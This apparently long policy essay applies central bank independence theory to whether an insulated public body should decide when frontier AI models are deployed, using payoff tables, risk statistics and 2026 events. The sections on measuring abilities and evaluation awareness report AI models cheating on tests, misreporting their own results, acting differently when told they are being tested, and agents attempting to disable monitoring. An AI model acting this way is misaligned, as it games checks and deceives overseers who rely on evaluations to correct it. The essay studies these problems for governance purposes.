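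For companies, the equivalent pressure comes from investors. In August 2026 the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on safety grounds, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough to carry on. The planned share sales evidently didn't force the two companies into the same decision. OpenAI later postponed its sale until the following year and released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The timing looks commercial, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cut its testing short.

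Share prices can reflect long-term risks. Investors who expect a company to face ruinous lawsuits in five years should pay less for its shares today. But they have no such reason to care about harm to strangers that the company will never pay for, so even perfectly patient shareholders could want a release that was bad for society. An official with a long term in office could stop it only with legal power over the company's releases, because the official's job security wouldn't by itself change the company's incentives.

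### Why each side deploys

Suppose developers A and B have each trained a powerful model that would be safer after another year of work. Each cell shows the value of the outcome to A, followed by its value to B.

| | B holds | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding. If B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by holding. So whatever B does, A does better by deploying. The same is true for B, so both deploy and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. This happens even though neither has broken a promise or ignored the future.

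Suppose A hands its decision to an insulated official. If the official wants the best result for A, the payoffs are unchanged and the official deploys. If the official is so cautious that they always hold, B deploys and gets 4 while A gets 0, which is worse for A than keeping the decision. This differs from the inflation case, where a government benefits from appointing a governor who dislikes inflation because workers then expect less inflation and ask for lower wage rises. Appointing an official who always holds doesn't restrain B, because B still does better by deploying.

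A more conditional mandate can work better. Suppose A's official must hold if B holds and deploy if B deploys, and A can see B's choice before making its own. B now gets 3 by holding and 1 by deploying, so it holds. A needs the official because, once B has held, A would be tempted to deploy and get 4. Anthropic's new policy partly adopts this kind of matching, since the company promises a serious effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar. But matching depends on seeing what the rival does, and B could use a model internally for months before A found out.

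The two developers might also restrain each other if they met repeatedly. Suppose that after one deployment, cooperation ends and both get 1 in every later round. A developer then does better by holding if it gives each round more than a third of the weight of the one before. Ordinary upgrades come often enough to make such restraint possible. But a developer that expected its first deployment to give it a permanent lead would have no later rounds to worry about.

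A body with authority over both developers could solve the problem directly. If it imposed a penalty of 2 for deploying early, deploying alone would bring 2 instead of 4, and deploying together would bring −1 instead of 1. Each developer would then do better by holding, whatever the other did. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, and an enforceable agreement between the two would also work.

This solution does not require the body to be independent of politicians. A government department could impose the same penalty if it had authority over both developers and they expected it to act. Racing is therefore an argument for giving some body wide authority. Independence would help only if the department was likely to waive the penalty, so the argument for protecting it from politicians comes from time inconsistency.

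A national regulator could cover Anthropic and OpenAI but not their Chinese competitors. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of AI models. If two governments think this way, A and B in the table could be countries rather than companies. An independent regulator in one of them would face the same choice as A's official, so some proposals would have a single body cover several countries.

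The outcome depends on the numbers in the table, which are assumptions. If deploying early were dangerous enough to be worth only 2 even to a developer that did it alone, each side would prefer to hold as long as the other did. They would then need a way to reassure each other rather than a penalty. Anthropic's argument relies on the opposite corner of the table, where a developer that holds alone does very badly. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and its most advanced training for 11 days in the autumn, and it stayed among the leading developers. But these pauses were too short to show much about what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

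### The American interventions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It asked developers to give the government voluntary access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models*. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a very different power, citing national security to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off all its customers to make sure it complied.

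Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

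Anthropic had an interest in describing the risk as small, and the government did not publish its own evidence in that letter. The complaint about procedure is stronger, because American officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, yet their involvement gave the company no reliable way to predict what the government would do. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that sets out a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

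Later that month OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It announced that, at the government's request, it would begin with a small group of trusted partners and tell officials who those partners were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer, and described this as the first American launch of a frontier model under a government-managed list. Yet the most powerful version, Sol, had not crossed the critical threshold for cyber abilities in OpenAI's own safety framework. The company linked the slow release to the order of 2 June, but Fortune (2026) noted that the official vetting system did not exist yet.

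Both companies called the interventions excessive. By mid-July the administration was considering an independent regulator, partly to give developers more certainty. Officials sped up their work after Kimi K3 contributed to a fall in AI share prices. Within about six weeks, the government had asked for voluntary cooperation, forced a company to withdraw its best models, and begun to worry that it was holding the industry back.

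This was unpredictable, but it doesn't fit the theory of time inconsistency very well. A government that changes course after hearing about a security flaw may simply be responding to new information. Tucker's criterion also concerns a settled policy that politicians struggle to keep, and the United States had no settled policy on when a model was safe enough to release, so insulated officials would have had no decision to hold the government to. If Congress had created an independent agency that summer, it would have had to either settle the policy first or leave the agency to invent one.

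### Stable rules for investors

Unpredictable government also creates a commitment problem for investors. In *Why Trump v. Slaughter won't scare off AI investment*, Jamison (2026) imagines a company deciding whether to spend $15 billion on data centres for training frontier models. Once the company has built them, it can't easily get the money back, so a government may be tempted to impose harsher rules. Investors foresee this and delay their projects, plan for shorter periods or demand higher returns. This is the same problem as with patents.

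A government would therefore like developers to believe two promises, that it will refuse deployment if they skip the safeguards and permit it if they provide them. The promises support each other, because a company has more reason to pay for safeguards if it knows they will be enough. A regulator that sometimes ignored missing safeguards and sometimes recalled models that had them would give companies little reason to provide them.

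Jamison doesn't think investors need officials whom the president can't dismiss. Congress writes the law, agencies have to follow procedures when they change their rules, and courts check that agencies stay within their powers. Together these usually prevent sudden changes. He points out that independent commissions have often shifted policy after elections even though their members are legally protected from dismissal. This is a good reason not to treat job security as the only source of stability.

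But the order to Anthropic took effect the day it arrived. The slow procedures Jamison relies on did not delay it, because the government used export controls instead of making a new rule. An independent AI agency alone would not have prevented this either, as long as the Commerce Department kept its power to act separately. To make its promises believable, a government would have to limit these other powers or say clearly when it would use them. Even then, a promise of stable rules would have to allow stricter ones if models became more dangerous, or it would protect investors by making the public bear the risk.

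### Haste or excessive caution?

Rogoff's conservative central banker helps because governments predictably err towards too much inflation. Many people who worry about AI assume that politicians would just as predictably err towards deploying it too hastily. Some evidence supports this assumption. Anthropic blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" for part of its change of policy in February, and the reaction to Kimi K3 showed how quickly competition with China can make safety checks seem dispensable.

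Politicians also have reasons to be too cautious. If a minister allows a model that then helps someone attack a hospital, people can easily see the victims and the minister's responsibility, but patients may never learn that a model the minister blocked would have helped to cure their disease. Workers who fear for their jobs and companies that fear new competitors may also ask for delay. In June, developers complained that the government was too cautious, and in July the same government was worried about too little speed.

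Appointing an unusually cautious official is risky if the direction of the error is uncertain. Suppose political pressure pushes decisions 2 units away from the best choice, sometimes towards haste and sometimes towards caution, and the harm is the square of the error. Without the appointment, the harm is always 4. An official who leans 2 units towards caution cancels out pressure towards haste, so the harm falls to 0. But when the pressure is towards caution, the error doubles and the harm rises to 16. The appointment therefore reduces the average harm only if the pressure is towards haste more than three-quarters of the time.

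McCallum's idea of a central banker who doesn't try to push output above its natural level fits AI better. An official who could ignore political pressure in both directions would make no error in this example, and nobody would need to predict which way the pressure would go. This is an argument for insulating officials without choosing them for their caution. But the argument depends on officials knowing the best choice, and even insulated officials can be biased. If the public blamed them for every accident but never for a delay, they would probably become too cautious.

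There may be a good reason to lean towards caution even if politicians have no bias. A government that waits too long to allow a model can still allow it later, although some people will have missed its benefits in the meantime, but it can't get dangerous weights back after letting a developer publish them. How much benefit people should give up to avoid such a mistake depends on their values, and independence from politicians doesn't give an official special authority to decide that.

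## Can an AI deployment mandate be written down and its results checked?

Even officials who could ignore political pressure would need to know what the public wanted from them, and someone would have to check whether they delivered it. Three of Tucker's criteria address these needs: a goal that can be specified, instruments that are likely to work, and capable oversight. A legislature could give an AI body a goal in at least four ways.

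### Four possible mandates

| Mandate | What officials would still decide | What outsiders could check within a year |
|---|---|---|
| "Deploy when safe" | What counts as safe | Very little |
| Keep the yearly probability of a catastrophe below a ceiling | How risky each model is, and which developers may use up the permitted risk | Whether the officials' estimates look reasonable |
| Require safeguards or a halt above listed capability thresholds | Whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards are good enough | Test results, and whether officials followed the list |
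| Deploy if expected benefits exceed expected harm | How likely each outcome is, and how to value lives, jobs and power | The arithmetic, but few of the numbers that go into it |

A mandate to "deploy when safe" would let officials choose the acceptable risk themselves. Taken literally, it would forbid every powerful model, because no developer can prove that a model will never contribute to a disaster, so in practice officials would read it as "safe enough". Tucker objects to this kind of "trust us" regime in bank supervision.

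A ceiling on risk is more precise. The law might require that all models in use together have less than a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. Officials would still have to divide the permitted risk among developers. If five developers each had a model with a 0.2% risk, they would use up the whole 1%, and a sixth would have to wait until officials withdrew an older model. A seemingly technical rule would therefore let officials decide which companies could sell their products. A 1% annual risk also amounts to a roughly 40% chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years, so a legislature might well want a lower ceiling.

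If a mandate tells officials to weigh benefits against harm, their decision can depend on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Deployment is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.5%. Two officials could both follow the mandate and reach opposite decisions. One who estimates the probability at 0.3% expects a net gain of $20 billion and approves the model, while one who estimates it at 1% expects a net loss of $50 billion and refuses.

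A list of capability thresholds is closest to what developers already use. Officials would have to make specific findings, such as whether a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and other experts could dispute those findings. But the list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, so officials could apply it perfectly and still miss a catastrophe that had another cause.

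### What a clean record shows

In his *Report to the Treasury Committee* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, explained to MPs how 15 months of decisions were meant to bring inflation back to 2%. He could account for them this way because he had monthly inflation figures to point to.

An AI body with a ceiling on catastrophic risk would have no such figure. In most years nothing would happen, whether the officials were careful or reckless. If the yearly probability of catastrophe is p, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 1%:

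0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n = 299, so the officials would need about 300 years without a catastrophe.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no catastrophe in an eight-year term | Clean years needed to show that the risk is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 5% | 66% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

An official who ran a 5% risk of an incident every year would have a two-in-three chance of finishing an eight-year term without one. An MP who initially thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 5% or 1% should, after eight years without an incident, be only 58% confident that it is 1%. A stricter ceiling is even harder to check, because a legislature that set it at 0.1% would need about 3,000 years without an incident to be 95% confident that the official was meeting it.

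Several systems running side by side would provide evidence faster. Twenty of them would provide 300 deployment-years of evidence in 15 years, but only if they were comparable and their risks were independent. Systems built on the same model share its flaws, and somebody who finds a way around the safeguards can attack them all at once. Frontier models also change so quickly that a safe year with one model may be weak evidence that its successor is safe.

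A clean record also can't show whether an official is too cautious, since one who refused every model would have a perfect record on catastrophes. Inflation targets address this problem because inflation that is too low also counts as a failure.

### Central banks already have one goal like this

An AI deployment mandate is closer to a financial stability objective than to an inflation target. In his New York speech *Central bank independence*, Bailey (2026) argued that no single number can capture financial stability, and that it is hard to say where acceptable risk ends and instability begins. He said that "success in the world of financial stability comes when nothing happens." The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Strategy* (2023) explains that the Bank has a statutory objective to protect and enhance the stability of the British financial system. The Bank's governing court must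 review its strategy at least every three years and consult the Treasury about it, but nobody sets a numerical target.

Parliament delegated this goal anyway, so a legislature can give insulated officials a task whose results it can't measure. But Bailey considers this arrangement weaker than the one for inflation. Financial stability received too little attention before the 2008 crisis and a great deal afterwards. Lobbying against the rules grows as a crisis recedes. The same would probably happen to an AI body. Eight years without a catastrophe would be poor evidence that officials had kept the risk low, but developers would cite them as evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary.

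Bailey also finds that pressure is strongest when officials regulate individual firms, because those firms have definite interests to defend. Deciding whether a company may release a model is this kind of regulation. In a later speech, *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), he accepted that criticism about who gains and loses applies more to financial stability than to monetary policy.

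Without a number to check, MPs ask for explanations. In July 2026 the Treasury Committee questioned Bailey, a senior official and two outside members of the committee responsible about the Bank's Financial Stability Reports (*Oral evidence*, 2026). An AI body could publish similar reports and answer similar questions, but its overseers would have less to compare its answers with. Many countries have had banking crises, so economists can study what came before them, and bank supervisors can at least measure how much capital a bank holds.

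Bailey's solution is to define financial stability more narrowly, as confidence that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in another. He admits that this may not cover everything people need from the financial system. His admission that the contract is weaker for financial stability is more persuasive because he heads an independent central bank and has an interest in showing that independence can work for this goal too. AI has no obvious equivalent of the pound, so a legislature would have to measure what models can do instead.

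### Measuring a model's abilities

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length is called the model's time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

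| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR regarded none of these figures as robust. Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. Counting cheating as failure would put Sol well below the threshold, and counting it as success would put it far above. If officials excluded the cheating attempts, the best estimate would be below the threshold, but they couldn't rule out a time horizon of more than five years of full-time work. Whether the law required extra safeguards for Sol would therefore depend on how officials treated cheating, even though the legislature had set the threshold.

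METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well have been right, but it was an expert judgement about mixed evidence. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on its private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A public body with a legal right to the information could remove this particular weakness.

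The method of measurement also changes. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Statistical offices also change how they calculate inflation, but these changes seldom halve the figure. They also don't skip a month for lack of capacity, whereas METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its estimate for a new model or prevent it from producing one.

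Even a good test can quickly become too easy. Specialists at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network and expected it to resist attack for months. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in under five and a half hours for about $50, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a Guardian report. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had also succeeded every time, but more slowly. The institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off and no security team watching the network. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model has a dangerous ability, but weaker evidence of what the public version could do to a real company.

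*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar problem with tasks that the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did so well on these tasks that its time horizon could be anywhere between eight minutes and an hour. A test that a model nearly always passes provides very little precision at the top of the scale, where officials would need it most.

### Models that recognise a test

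Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently as a result, a safety test may not show how it will behave with real users.

For example, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Some of Fable 5.2's answers also looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the grading software of flagging them by mistake, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it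 very tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. They found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose changed the results in opposite directions.

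A safety test may make one model look safer than it is and another look less safe, depending on how each model interprets the test. A central bank could allow for a price index that always overstated inflation by half a point. Officials can't make a similar correction by assuming that every model behaves a little worse than its test results suggest.

Companies have begun to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, but haven't yet established how this affects their behaviour. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts received a high score for this evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese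 AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

Better results can therefore be a cause for concern. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in published inflation from 4% to 2% doesn't raise this concern, because prices can't learn to avoid detection.

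### Who says that a threshold has been crossed?

OpenAI's safety framework has a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI judged that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. In November, it decided that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's statement that Astra was also its first public release to meet the High threshold for self-improvement.

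The evidence for the cybersecurity decision was mixed. In one internal test, Astra used recently disclosed browser flaws to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that no model broke into a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI chose the more cautious label and tightened its restrictions, although this made the new models less useful for legitimate security work. The decision shows that OpenAI does not always twist the evidence in its own favour.

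Anthropic was similarly cautious when its biological tests were inconclusive. A legislature would have to decide whether to adopt this approach, because "the model has the ability" and "nobody can show that it lacks the ability" are very different legal tests. Under the second test, worse measurement leads to more restrictions, and officials would have great power over developers because they would decide which doubts were reasonable.

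Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* finds that companies still do much of the testing internally, although they also use outside experts. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Even making a question multiple-choice instead of open-ended can change the result.

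Moving these decisions to a public body would remove the conflict of interest but not supply better tests. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which several legal duties depend on the term "severe risk". The Institute for Security and Technology points out in a commentary that the framework does not define the term. Experts also lack agreed methods for measuring self-improvement, loss of control and even the ability to help with biological or cyber attacks. Under the proposal, a government centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies it was supposed to measure.

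### When overseers can't check the answer

These difficulties affect the legislature as well as the officials. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that central bank accountability works because the overseers know enough to judge the bank's performance. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target and whether the governor's explanation makes sense, and can appoint someone else if it doesn't. These checks are largely independent, so a central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer questions, and politicians can still replace its leaders.

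Rost's main case is a superintelligent AI given limited authority by a constitution, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. He argues that the checks on such a system would fail together, because people who can't evaluate its work can't follow its reasoning, judge its answers or know when to replace it. Rost also says that the framework he applies, which comes from democratic theory, gives varied results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely satisfy it on accountability. This is his reply to the objection that such a framework was bound to reject rule by a machine that nobody understands.

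An AI body staffed by people is a different and easier case, because MPs can question and dismiss human officials without worrying that those officials will outwit the whole legislature. The problem of officials depending on AI systems that they can't fully check still applies, and Rost expects it to arise with systems that only give advice.

Suppose an official has to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the tests have produced a million pages of transcripts. The staff can't read them all, so they use another AI model to look for signs of danger, much as Anthropic already uses a model to score its audit transcripts. If the second model finds nothing, the official approves the release. When MPs later ask why, the official can describe the procedure but can't confirm that the second model was right, and the MPs are even less able to check. They can still dismiss the official, but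 they can't tell whether a bad outcome was due to poor judgement or bad luck.

This would matter less if the tools for checking models improved as quickly as the models. AISI has warned British policymakers that the tools are not keeping up, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a report in The Decoder.

Courts have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that American judges can check whether an agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, even if they can't tell whether the decision was correct. He suggests similar requirements for AI systems that help govern AI. He would also consider having humans set the most important risk thresholds while AI systems do some of the technical research.

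Officials can also test the scoring model by planting dangerous behaviour in some transcripts and counting how many of the planted faults it finds. OpenAI described something like this in October, when it tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to disable them. An MP needs no technical training to understand a result such as 95 of 100 planted faults found. This is a substantial answer to Rost, although people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

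### Are ordinary releases easier to monitor?

Defenders of delegation can reply that overseers can supervise most AI decisions without 300 years of evidence. In routine releases (class 1) and releases above a threshold with safeguards (class 2), overseers can count events that are much more common than catastrophes. For example, they could count how often officials placed a model below a threshold and later found that it belonged above. If they checked 29 releases properly and found no such mistake, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 10%. A regulator might handle that many releases in a year or two.

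Safeguards can also be tested, which matters for Tucker's requirement that an agency's instruments should work. Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI noticed that the models had become easier to trick into breaking their rules, and it adjusted the models. The security company Gray Swan compares models from different developers on 17 criteria. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in one Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against an Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. An official who had approved the Nvidia model as well protected could be asked to justify that decision.

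Even a low failure rate may be too high. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 90% chance of getting through at least once. Models' ability to recognise tests also complicates Gray Swan's comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of gaming its tasks, at 0.8% in 25 scenarios, but OpenAI found that it showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, which may partly explain the low rate.

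Incident reports from real use would help, because they don't depend on a test that the model might detect. But the law has to define what companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still has no settled definition of a critical incident. Developers would have reasons to describe an incident as minor, so reports could fall because models had become safer or because companies had become less candid. The body would need the power to inspect company records and to penalise companies that hide incidents.

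With those powers, the reply works well for routine releases and reasonably well for releases above a cyber threshold, where testers can build a network and see whether the model breaks in. It works less well for biological weapons, since nobody can realistically test the whole danger. For these decisions, a legislature could list thresholds, say how officials should treat doubtful results, and require them to publish their error rates and how long they took to decide. This mandate would be more like a central bank's mandate for financial stability than an inflation target.

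Emergency halts (class 4) leave less evidence to review. Overseers can check whether officials acted quickly and followed the procedure, but after a successful halt they can't observe what the model would have done if it had kept running. To show whether the halt was necessary, officials would have to rely on what testers found in the model afterwards.

There is no series of earlier cases to count when a transformative system (class 3) is first deployed, and tests for dangerous abilities might miss its most important effects. A legislature could require officials to publish their forecasts and answer their critics before deciding, but it would be judging the quality of an argument. By the time it could judge the result, the system might already have changed the economy that the forecasts described.

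## Does deploying transformative AI require choices that only elected bodies may make?

Better tests would help officials forecast what a transformative system might do, but officials cannot use any test to determine how much risk people ought to accept for its benefits. Under Tucker's fifth criterion, only elected politicians may make big choices about distribution, values and political power. The first deployment of a transformative system (class 3) seems to involve all three. Somebody has to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, who may lose income or power, how much weight to give future people, and whether it is fair to endanger people without their consent.

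Central banks make distributional choices too, so what matters is how big the choice is and whether the legislature has already made it.

### Two panels that agree on every fact

Suppose a government can deploy a system now or wait three years. Deploying now brings 30 units of benefit that waiting would forgo. It carries a 2% chance of irreversible disaster, compared with 1% after three more years of safety work. If D is the value of everything the disaster would destroy, deploying now is better when:

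30 > (0.02 − 0.01) × D

D must therefore be below 3,000 units. Experts might be able to estimate the benefit and the two probabilities, but D depends on what people value.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 186 million in three years. Suppose, very optimistically, that deploying now would save 150 million of them. If these lives are the 30 units of benefit, one unit is five million lives, and a disaster that killed all eight billion people alive would be a loss of 1,600 units. Panels that disagree about how to count future people then reach different decisions.

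| Whose lives the panel counts | Value of the disaster | Expected extra loss from deploying now | Net result of deploying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 1,600 | 16 | +14 |
| Also one future person for each person alive | 3,200 | 32 | −2 |
| Also ten future people for each person alive | 17,600 | 176 | −146 |

The first panel deploys and the second waits, although they accept the same forecasts and neither has made a mistake. The choice of panel members would therefore determine the decision.

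Depending on the facts, all three panels may make the same choice despite this disagreement. If three years of work would remove the risk entirely, deploying now would be worthwhile only for a D below 1,500, so all three would wait. If waiting would lower the risk only to 1.9%, deploying now would be worthwhile for any D below 30,000, so all three would deploy. But the facts of a real decision may not produce such agreement.

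Voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, as a reply defending *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out in the LessWrong discussion of the paper. They don't care very much about people in other countries either. A legislature could write these priorities into law and answer for them at the next election. Unelected officials who adopted them on their own authority would be deciding for everyone else how much future people should count.

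### The old, the sick and the young

Even people who ignore future generations can disagree about when to deploy. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

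The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting either risk if waiting would reduce it. In his basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the chance of disaster has fallen to:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without the system, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of disaster. Bostrom uses the average death rate for everyone. The next table instead applies the formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

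| Years left without the system | Acceptable risk at launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 13 years |

All three people want to maximize their life expectancy, and they agree about the danger. Yet the person with ten years left would accept almost a one-in-two chance of killing everyone, while the person with 60 years left would accept only something closer to one in eight. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they may miss their only chance of a cure if it is delayed by three years.

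This is a serious argument, and people who call for caution should not treat waiting as harmless. But people's interests don't determine what they believe is right. Bostrom acknowledges that an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes that the race towards superintelligence affects his chances of surviving to 65.

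Other value judgements also move the date. If people care 3% less about each additional year into the future, then at a 20% starting risk the best wait for the average person rises from eight months to more than two and a half years. Giving extra weight to the worst off brings the launch forward in Bostrom's analysis, while the view that a person has had a full life by about 70 pushes it back, because the old would have less to gain and the young more to lose.

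Bostrom rejects that last view, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf had expected them to give up more. A panel that weighs other people's lives for them could make the same mistake, however kind its members are.

The members' own circumstances could also affect their decision. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to wait, and the delay may never end. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but sees more danger in a single international body with broad discretion over timing. Selfishness can also favour deployment. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational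 gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk.

Legislators also tend to be well enough to work. But the old and the sick can vote for them, or against them.

### Income and political power

A net benefit of 30 units might consist of a gain of 50 for some people, perhaps shareholders and patients, and a loss of 20 for others, perhaps workers whose skills the system had made worthless. Unlike a borrower, who gains when interest rates fall again, a worker whose occupation disappears may not recover the loss.

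Legislators could vote on the deployment and on compensation for the losers together. An insulated AI body would not control taxes or benefits, so if it approved the system assuming that compensation would follow, it would be relying on a promise the legislature might not keep.

A loss of political power is harder to compensate for. A country that deployed first might gain a lasting military advantage over its neighbours. At home, the developer might become so important to the economy that no government dared to regulate it. Or a government that could replace its officials and soldiers with machines might need people's cooperation less. None of these outcomes is certain, but a decision can be a choice about political power even when its effects are uncertain.

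Elected politicians are not neutral about when to deploy transformative AI, since they could gain from it. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, calls the elected executive the last people who should control the creation of money, because they could use it to avoid asking the legislature for taxes. A president who alone decided when to deploy transformative AI, and could use it first, might become more independent of the legislature than any leader has by printing money.

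An "elected body" should therefore mean a legislature in which the opposition can also debate and vote. Elected politicians were ultimately responsible for the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, but the order was hardly the public decision that Tucker's criterion requires.

### A decision that nobody can take back

The Bank of England can reverse a mistaken rate rise at its next meeting. If its committee keeps making mistakes, Parliament can change its mandate or take the power away. Tucker defends central bank independence partly on the ground that the legislature sets the mandate and can rewrite or revoke it.

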